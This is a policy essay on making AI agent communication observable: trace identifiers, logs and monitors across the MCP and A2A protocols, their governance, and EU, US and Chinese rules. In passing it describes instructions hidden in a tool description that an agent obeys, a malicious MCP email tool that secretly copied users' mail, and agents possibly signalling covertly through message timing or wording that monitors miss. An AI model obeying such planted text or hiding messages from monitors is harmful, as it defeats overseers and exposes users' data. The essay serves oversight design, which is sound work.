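Chan and colleagues described most of these measures in *Visibility into AI Agents*, which appeared before either MCP or A2A. They set out options for identifiers, monitoring and logs, and called for more research, but did not argue for introducing the measures immediately.

An identifier can name a particular agent or show only that some agent was involved. Designers also have to decide which actions should carry it and who can see it. A bank handling a payment might need to know which agent sent it and on whose behalf, while a person in an online chat may only want to know that the other party isn't human. An identifier can also come with information such as safety test results or past incidents.

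Real-time monitoring checks an agent's activity as it happens. A monitor might detect that the lamp order costs ten times what the school usually spends, and pause it until a person approves. Pausing the order is enforcement, whereas flagging it for review is observability. Some problems appear only when a monitor compares many agents, as when several sellers' agents raise their prices together. A monitor has to respond immediately, so it works best for clear rules such as spending limits.

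Activity logs help investigators with problems that nobody thought to monitor. The company that runs an agent can log everything the agent does, while a tool provider sees only how agents use its tool. Some harms appear slowly. Bias in a hiring agent, for example, may become clear only after years of decisions, so the logs may have to outlast the agent.

These measures are easiest to apply when a company runs the agent for its users. Someone who runs a downloaded model on their own computer can leave out the identifier and keep no logs. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies renting out computing power could help oversee the largest deployments of this kind.

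### What the protocols provide

*Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (Kang and Diponegoro, 2026) compares the specifications of five protocols, as they stood in June 2026, to assess whether they could support groups of agents that make decisions together. It gives each protocol up to two points for each of six features: membership, deliberation, voting, recording dissent, referring decisions to a human, and audit.

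| Protocol | Purpose | Total score (out of 12) | Audit score (out of 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP | Connecting agents to tools | 1 | 1 |
| A2A | Delegating tasks to other agents | 1 | 0 |
| ACP | Structured messages and negotiation | 2 | 0 |
| ANP | Routing messages between agents | 0 | 0 |
| ERC-8004 | Recording agents' identity and reputation on a blockchain | 2 | 1 |

The low totals don't tell us much about observability, because they also count features such as voting, which agents don't need in order to buy lamps. The audit scores are more relevant. Full marks required a tamper-evident log from which someone could reconstruct exactly how a decision was made, and none of the five protocols defines one. ERC-8004 got one point because a blockchain keeps a tamper-evident history anyway. MCP got one for its structured responses and for tracking each connection.

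Exact reconstruction is a demanding standard, because a language model can respond differently to the same input. Kang and Diponegoro also graded only the specifications, and they mention that Amazon's platform for running agents has its own audit records. Companies can record more than a protocol requires. One of the five protocols, ACP, was arguably out of date. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, it had merged into A2A in August 2025.

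Since the comparison, MCP's July 2026 version has removed sessions, which tracked a connection across requests and were part of the reason MCP received its audit point. Each request now includes the name and version of the program that sent it. This makes a single log entry more informative, but investigators can no longer group entries by session number. They could group them by trace identifier instead if the sender supplies one.

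The same version standardized the names of MCP's trace fields. The proposal for this change, from Model Context Protocol, explains that if one developer called a field "traceparent" and another added a prefix to the name, their records would no longer match. The maintainers avoided this by writing down what existing kits already did. The changelog from Model Context Protocol (2026) lists this as a minor change. This shows how little work an early agreement can take, especially compared with the stock market's audit trail, which has to match different firms' order numbers every day. But the new text doesn't require anyone to send a trace identifier.

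A2A takes a similar approach. A 2025 version of its guidance for businesses said that agents "should" take part in tracing and pass the identifier on. In technical standards, "should" marks a recommendation rather than a requirement.

A2A's guidance puts the identifier in the header of a web request, while MCP puts it in a field inside the message. When the shop's agent receives the lamp order through A2A and checks the stock through MCP, it has to copy the identifier from one to the other. Copying it is simple because both protocols can use the same format, but the identifier can also get lost at this step.

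### Two ways of tracing through A2A

A2A also has an optional extension called Traceability, which Kang and Diponegoro describe as adding identifiers that link related events. Stephens, Bu and colleagues (2025), in *A2A Extensions*, a Google blog post, describe a more detailed record. An agent returns a structured list of the steps it took, each a call to a tool or another agent. If the called agent also supports the extension, its list can appear inside the calling agent's.

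With this extension, the shop's agent could tell the buying agent that it had checked the stock database and then contacted the courier. The software company could see the whole chain only if the courier's agent used the extension too. Otherwise, the list would show the call to the courier but nothing after it. The shop might also prefer not to give its customers this much detail about its work.

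Aion publishes a different A2A extension, also called Traceability. It sends the trace identifier forward with each request, but the receiving agent returns no trace. Companies record the details in their own or shared logging systems, where an investigator can look them up later. The shop would probably accept this design more readily, but the software company could learn much less without the shop's help.

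Two companies could therefore both support "Traceability" and still be unable to follow an order between them. Neither design is a tamper-evident log. Both are still new enough to change, but every company that adopts one makes it harder to agree on a single method later.

MCP's maintainers have been cautious about adding audit features. In March 2026 they listed audit trails among the problems businesses were running into, but expected to deal with most of them through optional extensions so that the basic protocol would not become "heavier for everyone else", according to Model Context Protocol. About five months later they published a new list of five priorities, which includes agent identity but not audit trails. According to Model Context Protocol, proposals outside these priorities wait longer for review.

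### The cost of storing and checking messages

Storing messages between agents should be cheap. *Characterizing AI Service Traffic for 6G* (2026) reports measurements of 397 exchanges between agents in a test system built to help plan future mobile networks. The exchanges averaged about 6,000 bytes of network traffic, so a million of them would fill six gigabytes. At an assumed price of two cents per gigabyte per month, storing that much for a year would cost about $1.40.

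Other designs produce much more data. A personal assistant in the same tests averaged about 54,000 bytes per exchange. *ANT* (2026), a dataset of agents' network traffic, contains about 33 megabytes per task because it includes everything the agents sent and received. Investigators would rarely need all of that to find out who ordered 300 lamps.

Checking the messages costs more than storing them. A 6,000-byte exchange is about 1,500 tokens (fragments of words) for a language model, so at an assumed price of ten cents per million tokens, checking a million exchanges costs $150. That is roughly 100 times the price of storing them for a year, but only a small fraction of a cent per exchange. A monitor that has to approve each message before it goes out also adds a delay.

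People can check only a small share of the exchanges between agents. Suppose a system handles a million exchanges a day and 100 of them are harmful. An automated monitor catches 90 of the harmful ones but wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest, or about 5,000. If a reviewer needs three minutes per case and works eight hours a day, checking the flagged exchanges takes 32 reviewers, and fewer than one in 50 of those exchanges will be harmful. Reading every exchange without the monitor would take 6,250 reviewers.

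The alternative is to make agents stop and ask. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) cites a survey in which 68% of those deploying agents limited what the agents could do, typically to no more than ten steps before a person intervened. Such a limit becomes more burdensome as tasks get longer. Approval also helps only if the person sees the right information. The school's office manager would probably have approved an order for "30 of item 4471", because the order doesn't mention boxes.

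None of the five protocols that Kang and Diponegoro examined defines when an agent must refer a decision to a person. MCP lets a tool request input from the user during a task, but the tool's developer decides when.

### Recording the message or only the metadata

A company can protect its users' privacy by recording only metadata, such as which agents exchanged messages, when, and which tools they used. MCP's July 2026 version makes this easier. Requests sent over the web must now name the operation and the tool in their headers, so a company can log both without opening the message. According to Model Context Protocol, servers reject any request whose headers don't match its contents, so a sender can't name one tool in the header and use another.

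The dispute over the lamps can be settled only if somebody keeps the messages themselves, because metadata would not include the quantity. Metadata would show that the buying agent contacted the shop, and perhaps that the shop's agent used a stock-checking tool.

Metadata can also reveal a lot. If an agent contacts a cancer clinic and then a life insurer, the names alone may be enough to worry its user. ANT collects 3,114 agent tasks to test how well an observer can infer from network traffic what an agent is doing and whether it is risky. A company could use the same techniques to detect dangerous agents, but they could also let a stranger spy on harmless ones.

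Trace identifiers create a similar risk. A proposal from Kubernetes, a system for running software across many computers, would send a user identifier along with the trace, which would help investigators find out who authorised an action. But in the lamp order, the courier would also receive an identifier for the person at the school who placed the order, which it doesn't need for the delivery. A random code that only the software company could link to a name would help investigators nearly as much. The stock market's audit trail now uses customer codes in much the same way.

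Some business customers don't want anyone to keep their messages. Chan and colleagues reported in 2024 that several cloud companies offered these customers language models without permanent logs, while still checking for abuse in real time. Google's version kept records for 72 hours. Such arrangements protect trade secrets, but if the school complained a week later, there would be little left to investigate.

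Chan and colleagues also suggest limiting who can see the records. Most people who study agents need only totals, and others can work with records without names. Investigators could get identifiable records for a specific case after showing why they need them. Each company could also keep its own messages and give an outsider only the codes calculated from them. In a dispute, the company would release the relevant messages, and the outsider could use the codes to check whether the company had changed them.

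Even a complete set of messages may miss some of what agents convey to one another, for example through the timing or wording of messages that look ordinary.

### How many connections are there?

Estimates of MCP's size depend heavily on what people count. The protocol connects agents to servers, programs that each offer one or more tools. Stein found 73,338 potential servers by February 2026, and Bucknall and colleagues use this figure to argue that MCP has grown far faster than the early internet. But Stein then removed duplicates, documentation, unrelated code and entries that nobody had recommended, which left 19,388 servers offering 177,436 tools.

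*A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found 7,973 servers, counting only those that responded over the internet. This figure leaves out the many servers that run on a user's own computer and includes test systems that nobody relies on.

About 41% of the servers that Zhou and colleagues found let anyone use their tools without logging in. Most of those they examined more closely were tests or demonstrations, but one exposed more than 5,000 customer records. A server without a login can log a request but can't identify who sent it.

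Downloads are a rough measure of MCP use. Stein found 78 million downloads of MCP servers between November 2024 and February 2026, 90% of them for software development and other computing work. The share of downloads for tools that change something, such as a file or a bank balance, rose from 27% to 65%. Most of these tools supported work with moderate stakes, but tools for financial transactions were growing quickly. Stein took part in a trial with British financial authorities to monitor them.

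By July 2026, developers were downloading the software kits for building MCP programs nearly half a billion times a month, according to Model Context Protocol (2026). Stein's figure counts finished servers, so the two aren't comparable. Neither measures how often agents use a tool. One company can generate thousands of downloads by installing the same program on a new virtual machine for each test, and a server that runs on the internet may need no download.

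### How much traffic passes between agents?

None of these counts covers messages between agents. The main evidence for those is a list of users that the Agentic AI Foundation published when A2A joined it in August 2026. Huawei uses A2A to connect its phones' built-in assistant with other companies' apps, and Tencent's WeChat lets such assistants start messages and calls. The foundation also reports use in finance and supply chains. Google and PayPal are extending A2A to shopping, with a separate protocol to authorise payments.

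The announcement doesn't give the number of messages, payments or users. It says more than 150 organisations support A2A, the same figure the Linux Foundation gave in April, but an organisation can support a standard without using it much. The Linux Foundation described A2A as becoming a core part of modern computing, but in August, Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026) still called it an emerging standard.

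Researchers have had to create some of the traffic they study. The measurements for future mobile networks came from a test system, and the ANT researchers ran their own agents because existing datasets didn't pair network traffic with a full record of what an agent did. Companies that host agents may have much better figures on real use.

### Is either protocol load-bearing?

Whether MCP is load-bearing depends not only on its installed base, which is large, but also on whether people have a working fallback and how quickly an outage would cause losses. Most tools that agents reach through MCP belong to services that people can also use directly. At Honeycomb, whose customers use its software to monitor their own systems, agents make nearly 20% of all interactive queries each month, according to an executive quoted in MCP's July announcement. Other users presumably make the rest, and could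 take over some of the agents' work in an outage.

Some software teams probably already depend on MCP, because they have reorganised their work around coding agents. Dependence on A2A is less certain. WeChat users can still send messages themselves, and a school can still order lamps from a website. Financial and supply chain companies may have fewer alternatives, but the announcement doesn't describe their use of A2A in enough detail to tell.

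Fallbacks can disappear without anyone deciding to remove them. If most customers start ordering through agents, a shop may stop answering the telephone and maintaining its website. Staff who once placed orders by hand may leave or forget how. Counting the messages between agents would not reveal this, so anyone who wants to know when agents become load-bearing would have to ask companies what they would do if their agents stopped working for a day.

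### Two possible signs of lock-in

MCP already has trouble removing an old feature. Its original method for registering client programs was the preferred choice for only eight months, but MCP still supports it as a fallback. The maintainers formally marked it for retirement in July 2026. They can remove it in July 2027 at the earliest, according to Model Context Protocol's *Deprecated Features* (2026), after it has been a fallback for 20 months, and they may decide to wait longer.

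Zhou and colleagues found flaws in how 96.6% of the servers they tested handled this method, but they could fully test only 119. These came from the 1,118 servers that advertised the old registration method, out of 2,428 that used the same general login system. The 96.6% therefore doesn't apply to MCP servers in general, and the study doesn't show that servers using the newer method are safer.

The second possible sign is Anthropic's refusal, in April 2026, to restrict MCP's software to launching verified tool programs. Developers of existing programs would have had to comply with the restriction, and makers of client software would have had to enforce it. Bucknall and colleagues expect such coordination to become harder as MCP grows. However, Anthropic put the responsibility on application developers, as MCP's security policy now makes clearer, and it might have refused even when MCP had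 only ten users.

However, MCP's maintainers can still make disruptive changes. The July 2026 version removed sessions, which many developers relied on, and those who had built their programs around session numbers had to rewrite parts of their code. The four main software kits supported the new version on the day it came out. If MCP were thoroughly locked in, its maintainers would probably not have attempted this change.

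The MCP maintainers could also have required trace identifiers. The July version required the tool's name in the header of a web request but left the trace identifier optional, though both are short labels that software can add automatically. Companies that run MCP servers benefit immediately from the tool's name because they can use it to direct traffic. Much of the benefit of a trace identifier goes to whoever later investigates a problem across several companies. This may be why the maintainers required only the tool's name, although they haven't given this reason.

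Changes like these may become harder to make. The maintainers say they don't intend to keep breaking existing software, and they now promise at least 12 months between marking a feature for retirement and removing it. This makes MCP more dependable for businesses, but it also means that if they choose a poor format for audit records, the maintainers will have to support it for at least a year after they replace it.

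### Who controls the protocols?

Anthropic gave MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025, and A2A joined the following August. The foundation is part of the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts shared software projects. Bucknall and colleagues examined its rules and found that a few technology companies hold most of the power.

Eight companies, the most the charter allows, have the highest level of membership: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Each appoints one member of the governing board, which controls the budget and considers new projects. Members at the next level share one seat, and everyone else has none. For the first three years, Anthropic, Block and OpenAI can each veto changes to the charter, including raising the eight-company limit.

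MCP's two lead maintainers have ultimate authority and hold their positions for life. Six core maintainers under them make the final technical decisions. All of them work for the same eight companies. The wider community can't remove a lead maintainer, and only the lead maintainers can propose changes to these rules.

The Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards, chooses many of its leaders through a committee of ten randomly selected participants. Participants can also start a process to remove a leader. In practice the organization is less open than these rules suggest, since the most influential 10% of contributors wrote between 32% and 42% of its draft standards from 2010 to 2019. Critics also complain that companies pay employees to take part.

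Concentrated control could make observability easier to introduce. Two people could make trace identifiers a priority for MCP, whereas US stock exchanges needed four years to produce an approved plan for their audit trail. Bucknall and colleagues acknowledge that a small leadership might be good for security for the same reason. But the leaders could also reject a useful measure because it would inconvenience their employers, though Bucknall and colleagues don't claim that anyone is abusing this power.

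MCP's maintainers control what the specification says, but they can't make other people follow it. Chrome could refuse to open a website whose certificate was missing from the public logs, but the maintainers have no similar way to block a message that lacks a trace identifier. The closest equivalents to Chrome are the popular AI applications, the official software kits and the cloud platforms where companies run their agents. If a kit added trace identifiers automatically, they would appear in messages from many developers who had never thought about the issue, although those developers could still turn the feature off.

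Several of these control points belong to the companies that lead the foundation. For example, Microsoft, Google and Amazon support A2A on their cloud platforms and could require agents there to pass on trace identifiers. The companies would also have to pass on identifiers for their own agents, which would make it easier for outsiders to trace a mistake back to the companies.

An order like the school's also crosses from A2A to MCP, so both projects would have to adopt compatible rules. They now belong to the same foundation, whose technical committee can promote common practices. But MCP's core maintainers still have the final say over MCP's technical direction, so the committee would have to persuade them.

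## When should observability of agent communication be required?

No law appears to require companies to pass a shared trace identifier from one AI agent to the next. The closest general duty is in the EU's AI Act, which will require logs for certain high-risk systems, but not until December 2027. The case for an early requirement is strongest for identifiers, because they work only if every company in a chain passes them on. It is weaker for stored logs, which a company can start keeping on its own at any time, and weakest for live access by the authorities.

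### What the law requires now

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, reserves many of its strictest duties for "high-risk" AI. This includes software that screens job applicants or assesses people's credit, and AI safety components in products such as lifts and medical devices. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. Under Articles 19 and 26, the companies that supply and use them must keep the logs they control for at least six months, or longer if the system's purpose requires it. An authority can ask the supplier for access to the logs if it gives its reasons.

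These duties were due to start in August 2026 for uses such as hiring, and a year later for regulated products. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively. Lawmakers blamed delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities, which they feared would make compliance much more expensive. In effect, they judged that starting before the standards were finished would cost more than waiting.

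A high-risk system's log could include the messages it exchanges with other agents, but the Act doesn't mention a shared identifier. If an employer's hiring agent asks another company's agent to book interviews, the employer's log might record the request, but nothing in the Act requires the two companies to keep matching records. An agent that orders desk lamps isn't high-risk, so the logging rules for high-risk systems don't apply to it.

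Systems on the market before the start date are exempt from the duties until their design changes significantly. The European Union has clarified that this exemption covers a whole model, so a company that has lawfully sold one unit before the start date can keep selling identical ones after it. US telephone companies wanted similar treatment for switch models designed before 1995, but lost in court. The exemption gives AI companies a reason to launch products before December 2027, and they will probably argue over what counts as a significant change, as the telephone companies did. But agents may lose the exemption fairly quickly because their makers update them often.

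The United States has no comparable federal duty. The standards institute NIST is developing voluntary guidelines through a programme it launched in February 2026. According to NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), the programme supports industry-led standards and open agent protocols, and funds research into how agents can prove their identity to people and to each other.

In a related concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked how agents could log their actions and intentions in a tamper-proof way. The project they proposed would start with agents inside a business and leave out external agents from untrusted sources, so a shop whose agent takes orders from strangers' agents would get little help from it at first. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, but the demonstration project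 was still only planned that autumn (Galluzzo, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, 2026). Doug Cossa, a US intelligence official, said in August that the government had no unified way to identify its own AI agents across agencies (PYMNTS, *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents*, 2026).

China's standards deal most directly with contact between agents. In June 2026 its market regulator released seven national standards on how agents identify themselves, find one another, work together and call tools, according to *China unveils national AI agent standards to accelerate interoperable AI ecosystem* (Li, 2026). The regulator wants a single identity system for all AI agents, according to *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard* (Cao, 2026), but it is unclear whether companies have to use it. In November a state research institute and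 19 other organisations, including Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent, signed a voluntary pact that promises shared infrastructure and ways for agents to establish trust, according to *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (ChinaTechNews, 2026).

Singapore published a voluntary governance framework for agents in January 2026, and the UK has no law dedicated to AI.

Some financial rules written for older software also apply to AI agents. Since January 2018, an EU investment firm that reports a trade has had to identify the person or algorithm that decided to make it. An AI agent that picks shares would presumably count as an algorithm. But the report doesn't have to include the messages the agent exchanged with other agents before it decided.

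### Is internet history a lower bound?

Bucknall and colleagues advise policymakers to treat the difficulty of securing the internet late as a lower bound on the difficulty agent protocols could face. They don't argue for this separately, but their paper contains several reasons to expect agents to be harder to secure.

Engineers already had working methods for encrypting web traffic and signing internet routes, and the delay came from getting people to use them. But many weaknesses of AI agents have no reliable fix yet. For example, someone can hide instructions in a tool's description, and an agent that reads it may obey them. Bucknall and colleagues compare this to phishing, though people's susceptibility to scams changes little from year to year. Companies replace the models behind agents every few months, and each new model may have different weaknesses.

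Agent protocols have also spread faster than the internet did, so their developers have had far less time to correct early mistakes.

The lack of reliable fixes matters less for observability than for security, because developers already know how to pass a label along a chain of messages, and both main agent protocols describe a way to do it. But a label doesn't reveal everything. Bucknall and colleagues mention an unofficial MCP tool for sending email through the Postmark service. It gained users' trust over 15 versions, then began secretly copying their emails to an outside server. A trace would have shown that an agent used the tool, but not that the tool was sending copies elsewhere.

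In other ways, agents should be easier to change than the internet was. Tens of thousands of networks each had to decide whether to secure their routes, whereas many companies build their agents with models, software kits and cloud platforms from a few large suppliers, any of which could turn on trace identifiers by default.

Frequent updates help too. A company that hosts a model can replace it for every customer at once, whereas an aircraft can stay in service for more than 40 years. Bucknall and colleagues acknowledge that such updates could improve security. But replacing a model doesn't update the thousands of small MCP servers it connects to, and some of those servers are probably no longer maintained.

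AI has also made software much easier to rewrite, so adding a trace identifier to a typical agent program should now be a small job.

Writing the code is only part of the work when somebody else maintains the software. The maintainers have to check a proposed change, approve it and release a new version, and users then have to install that version. AI can help with the checking, but it can't make the maintainers or the users act.

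Observability across companies depends on decisions by the software's many separate owners. Making code cheaper to write would therefore probably save more on engineering than on coordination.

The history of the internet is therefore useful for predicting which parts of the work will be hard, but less useful for predicting how hard they will be. Independent companies will probably still take a long time to agree, even if each can change its own code in an afternoon. The evidence is too weak to call this history a "lower bound" for observability.

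### When retrofitting is cheap

The earlier worked example assumed that retrofitting a monitor costs four times as much as building it into a new system. Suppose AI removes this difference and makes a poor standard cheap to revise, so that building in a monitor, retrofitting one and revising the standard each cost $100 per system. The size of the network and the chance of choosing the wrong standard do not change.

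| Starting year | Cost of fitting | Expected cost of revision | Total | Total with $5m of harm per unobserved year | Total with yearly harm of $100 per connected system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $16m | $8m | $24m | **$24m** | $24m |
| 1 | $16m | $4m | $20m | $25m | $21m |
| 2 | $16m | $1.6m | $17.6m | $27.6m | **$20.6m** |
| 3 | $16m | $0.8m | $16.8m | $31.8m | $23.8m |
| 4 | $16m | $0 | **$16m** | $36m | $31m |

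Delay no longer adds to the cost of installing a monitor, so each year of waiting saves money, and year 4 is the cheapest time to start. But if the monitor would prevent $5 million of harm a year, year 0 is cheapest, at $24 million compared with $36 million for year 4. Where retrofits are cheap, the case for acting early has to rest on the harm prevented rather than the installation cost.

In this example, starting in year 0 is best if monitoring would prevent more than $4 million of harm a year. If AI cut all three costs to $10 a system, the threshold would fall to $400,000, because waiting would save only a tenth as much. Cheaper software therefore weakens the case for waiting as well as the case for starting early.

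Harm would probably grow with the network. The last column assumes $100 of avoidable harm a year for each connected system, so the harm is small in the early years and large in the later ones. Under that assumption, year 2 is the cheapest time to start, which supports waiting for a while but acting before the network gets large.

These totals also assume that people learn what to record without using a monitor. If they could learn only by using one, the chance of error would stay at 50%. Every starting year would then cost $24 million before counting harm, and even a small amount of harm would favour year 0.

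Nobody seems to have estimated how much harm shared records of agents' messages would avert. The amount may be very small while agents mostly order supplies and write code that people check, and much larger if they start moving large sums of money among themselves. The example leaves out the cost of getting companies to agree, which could keep rising even if retrofitting each system stays at $100.

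### Comparing four policies

Governments could require observability everywhere now, wait until people depend on agents to a measured degree, make rules for particular sectors, or leave the matter to voluntary standards. The costs would fall on different people:

| Policy | Who pays | What happens to older systems | How the rule changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| General mandate now | Every company that runs agents, and its customers | Retrofit by a deadline, or an exemption | Lawmakers or a regulator amend it |
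| Trigger | Companies in markets past the threshold, plus a smaller cost to everyone for measuring use | Retrofit within a set time after the trigger | The regulator adjusts the format or threshold before the duty starts |
| Sector rules | Companies in the sector and their customers | The sector's regulator sets a timetable | The regulator's ordinary rule-making |
| Voluntary standards | Companies that adopt them, and the developers of shared software | No change until their owners choose to update | The standard's maintainers publish a new version |

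#### A general mandate

A general mandate would cover every company in a chain from the same day, at least within one country. No company would have to go first and bear a cost that its competitors avoid. And if agreement becomes harder as agent protocols spread, it is easiest to get now.

It is hard to know what to mandate. Two incompatible A2A extensions are both called Traceability, and both are too new to have been tested much in real disputes. The EU set dates for its logging duties before the standards were ready, then had to move the dates. Bucknall and colleagues point out that mandates and similar pressure can spread a secure method only after engineers have defined it and put it into the protocol. They also warn that formal standards bodies may be too slow to keep up with industry projects.

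A mandate would also burden people who pose little risk, such as a student whose agent checks bus times. Lawmakers could exempt small operators, but an investigator might then be unable to trace an order that passed through one of them.

Any exemption for older systems needs an end date. Chrome's exemption for unlogged website certificates had one because the certificates expired. The EU's exemption for existing high-risk AI systems generally lasts as long as their design stays the same, though the original AI Act set a deadline of August 2030 for systems meant for public authorities.

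#### A trigger based on dependence

A trigger would delay the requirement until agents mattered enough to justify it. For example, a regulator could require shared records once agents placed a tenth of the orders in a market, or once a fifth of companies said they couldn't operate for a day without agents.

The EU's Digital Services Act already uses a trigger based on user numbers. Online platforms publish these numbers every six months, and the strictest duties apply to those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Companies sometimes dispute the figures. The online retailer Zalando challenged its classification, partly over how the European Commission had counted its users, and lost in the EU's General Court in 2025. Dependence on an automated system would be harder to measure than user numbers, because measuring it requires knowing whether a company's fallback would work.

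The threshold also has to allow for the time companies need to comply. If the use of agents doubles every year and companies need two years, the threshold has to be a quarter of the level of use at which regulators want full coverage. If companies need four years, it has to be a sixteenth of that level, which might be so low that the policy would hardly differ from an immediate mandate.

Regulators also need some observability to know when the trigger has been reached. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from August 2026, explains that businesses may struggle to tell an agent from a person if the agent logs in with that person's password. If shops can't recognise agents, nobody can count the orders agents place.

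EU lawmakers recently rejected a different kind of trigger, a conditional start for the high-risk duties that the European Commission had proposed. Parliament and the member states' governments preferred fixed dates, according to Foxxelabs' *EU AI Omnibus Talks Lock in Fixed Deadlines*. Companies can plan more easily around a fixed date, but it applies whether or not the standards are ready. A trigger with a latest possible date would be a compromise. Companies would know the deadline, and regulators could start the duty earlier if dependence grew quickly.

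#### Sector rules

Sector rules would begin where mistakes do the most harm. Banks and hospitals already keep detailed records for their regulators, and NIST names financial transactions and health information as areas that need firm proof of who did what. A specialist regulator can also fit the installation of monitoring into an industry's routine, as the FAA did when it let airlines upgrade flight data recorders during major overhauls.

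Starting with one sector would let other industries learn from its experience. If the first banks to use a record format found that it left out something investigators needed, everyone else could avoid the same mistake. The banks would bear most of the cost, although they might also gain the most from better records.

However, agents can cross between sectors. A patient's agent might book a scan at a clinic, ask an insurer to approve it and pay the remainder through a bank. If regulators in health, insurance and banking each chose a different log format, investigators would have to translate between them, as the SEC had to do with its separate records of stock and options trading. The regulators could avoid much of this work by agreeing on a common identifier and then setting their own rules about what to log.

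#### Voluntary standards

Voluntary standards are the main approach today. They don't force costs on anyone, and the bodies that write them can correct a mistake without waiting for a legislature. Flanagan (2026), in *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards*, looked at the two bodies responsible for many web and internet standards and found less duplication between them than might be expected. This is mildly encouraging for anyone hoping a common method will emerge without a law, though several other bodies are working on standards too.

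Progress on audit features has been slower. Kang and Diponegoro noted in June 2026 that A2A's extension system could in theory support voting, referral of decisions to humans and tamper-evident records. More than six months after the system became available, they found no proposals to add these features. They still expected the gap to narrow within 6 to 12 months, partly because another protocol, ERC-8004, had added reputation scores about six months after researchers pointed out that it lacked them.

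A voluntary standard is weak mainly because companies can ignore it, and those with the most to hide have the most reason to do so. QUIC's optional spin bit was used on few connections because the companies that would have had to send it gained little from doing so. Trace identifiers could go largely unused for the same reason.

Governments and large companies could improve these incentives without a general law by buying only agents that pass on identifiers. For security, Bucknall and colleagues similarly suggest that large buyers could demand certified MCP servers, free tools could automate the certification, and the official software kits could warn users before their agents connect to an uncertified server. However, government purchasing has a mixed record. US agencies had to adopt DNSSEC and ask for OSI equipment, but neither became common elsewhere.

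### Separate dates for identifiers, logs and live access

Trace identifiers add little overhead but are hard to introduce late, because a company that drops one can prevent investigators from linking the rest of the chain. Suppose an order passes through four companies. For investigators to trace nine in ten such orders from end to end, each company would have to pass the identifier on about 97% of the time, assuming independent failures. A voluntary standard is unlikely to achieve that unless software passes on the identifier automatically.

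A modest early rule could require any agent that receives a trace identifier to pass it on. Companies wouldn't have to log anything new, and the developers of the main software kits could do most of the work. The identifier could be a random code with a version number. If agents never became load-bearing, companies would have wasted fairly little. Even this rule would benefit from a trial first, to check that identifiers are preserved when passed from A2A to MCP and back.

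Identifying the agents themselves is harder. People often let agents log in with their users' passwords, so an agent's actions may appear in a company's log as a person's. NIST says businesses can avoid this by using existing standards to give each agent its own credentials. The equivalent methods for consumers' agents are still at an early stage, so a requirement for verified identity could start with agents that businesses run. Consumers' agents could begin with a label saying that an agent is involved. Dishonest users would leave it out, but regulators could still use the labels to estimate roughly how much people rely on agents.

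NIST also describes a newer design, the transaction token, which would carry details of what the user had authorised along a chain of agents. In the school's lamp order, such a token might have included a spending limit, and the shop's agent could have refused an order for 300 lamps. Because the token would enforce limits as well as support observability, a mistake in it could block a legitimate order, so it needs more testing than a plain trace identifier.

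Stored logs are less urgent because a company can start keeping them without waiting for anyone else. Starting late doesn't make logging much more expensive, but the company can't recover records of what happened before it began. That loss matters little for lamp orders but a great deal for payments or medical decisions, so the date when logging becomes mandatory could vary by sector. How long companies must keep their logs could vary too. A few months may be enough to settle a delivery dispute, but a pattern of unfair hiring could take years to detect.

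Logs also create risks from the first day, because they can be stolen and may reveal users' private business. This is a reason to require them first where the stakes are high, and to let companies delete them when they are no longer useful. Where logging starts later, the logs will be much easier to combine if messages already carry trace identifiers.

Live access by authorities carries the greatest risk, as it did in telephone networks. If authorities could also pause or redirect agents, an intruder who took over their system might be able to do the same.

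The company that runs an agent is usually in a better position to stop it than an official watching its messages. Supporters of live access could argue that agents act too quickly for investigators to rely on records, since a group of them might empty a bank account or drive down a share price within seconds. At that speed, an official watching live would often be too slow as well. EU rules already require firms that trade by algorithm to be able to cancel all their own outstanding orders at once.

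A similar duty for companies that run agents would deal with many emergencies without giving outsiders access to the companies' systems. If investigators later found that some companies couldn't or wouldn't stop their agents, lawmakers would have a specific reason to consider live access and a better idea of the least access they would need.
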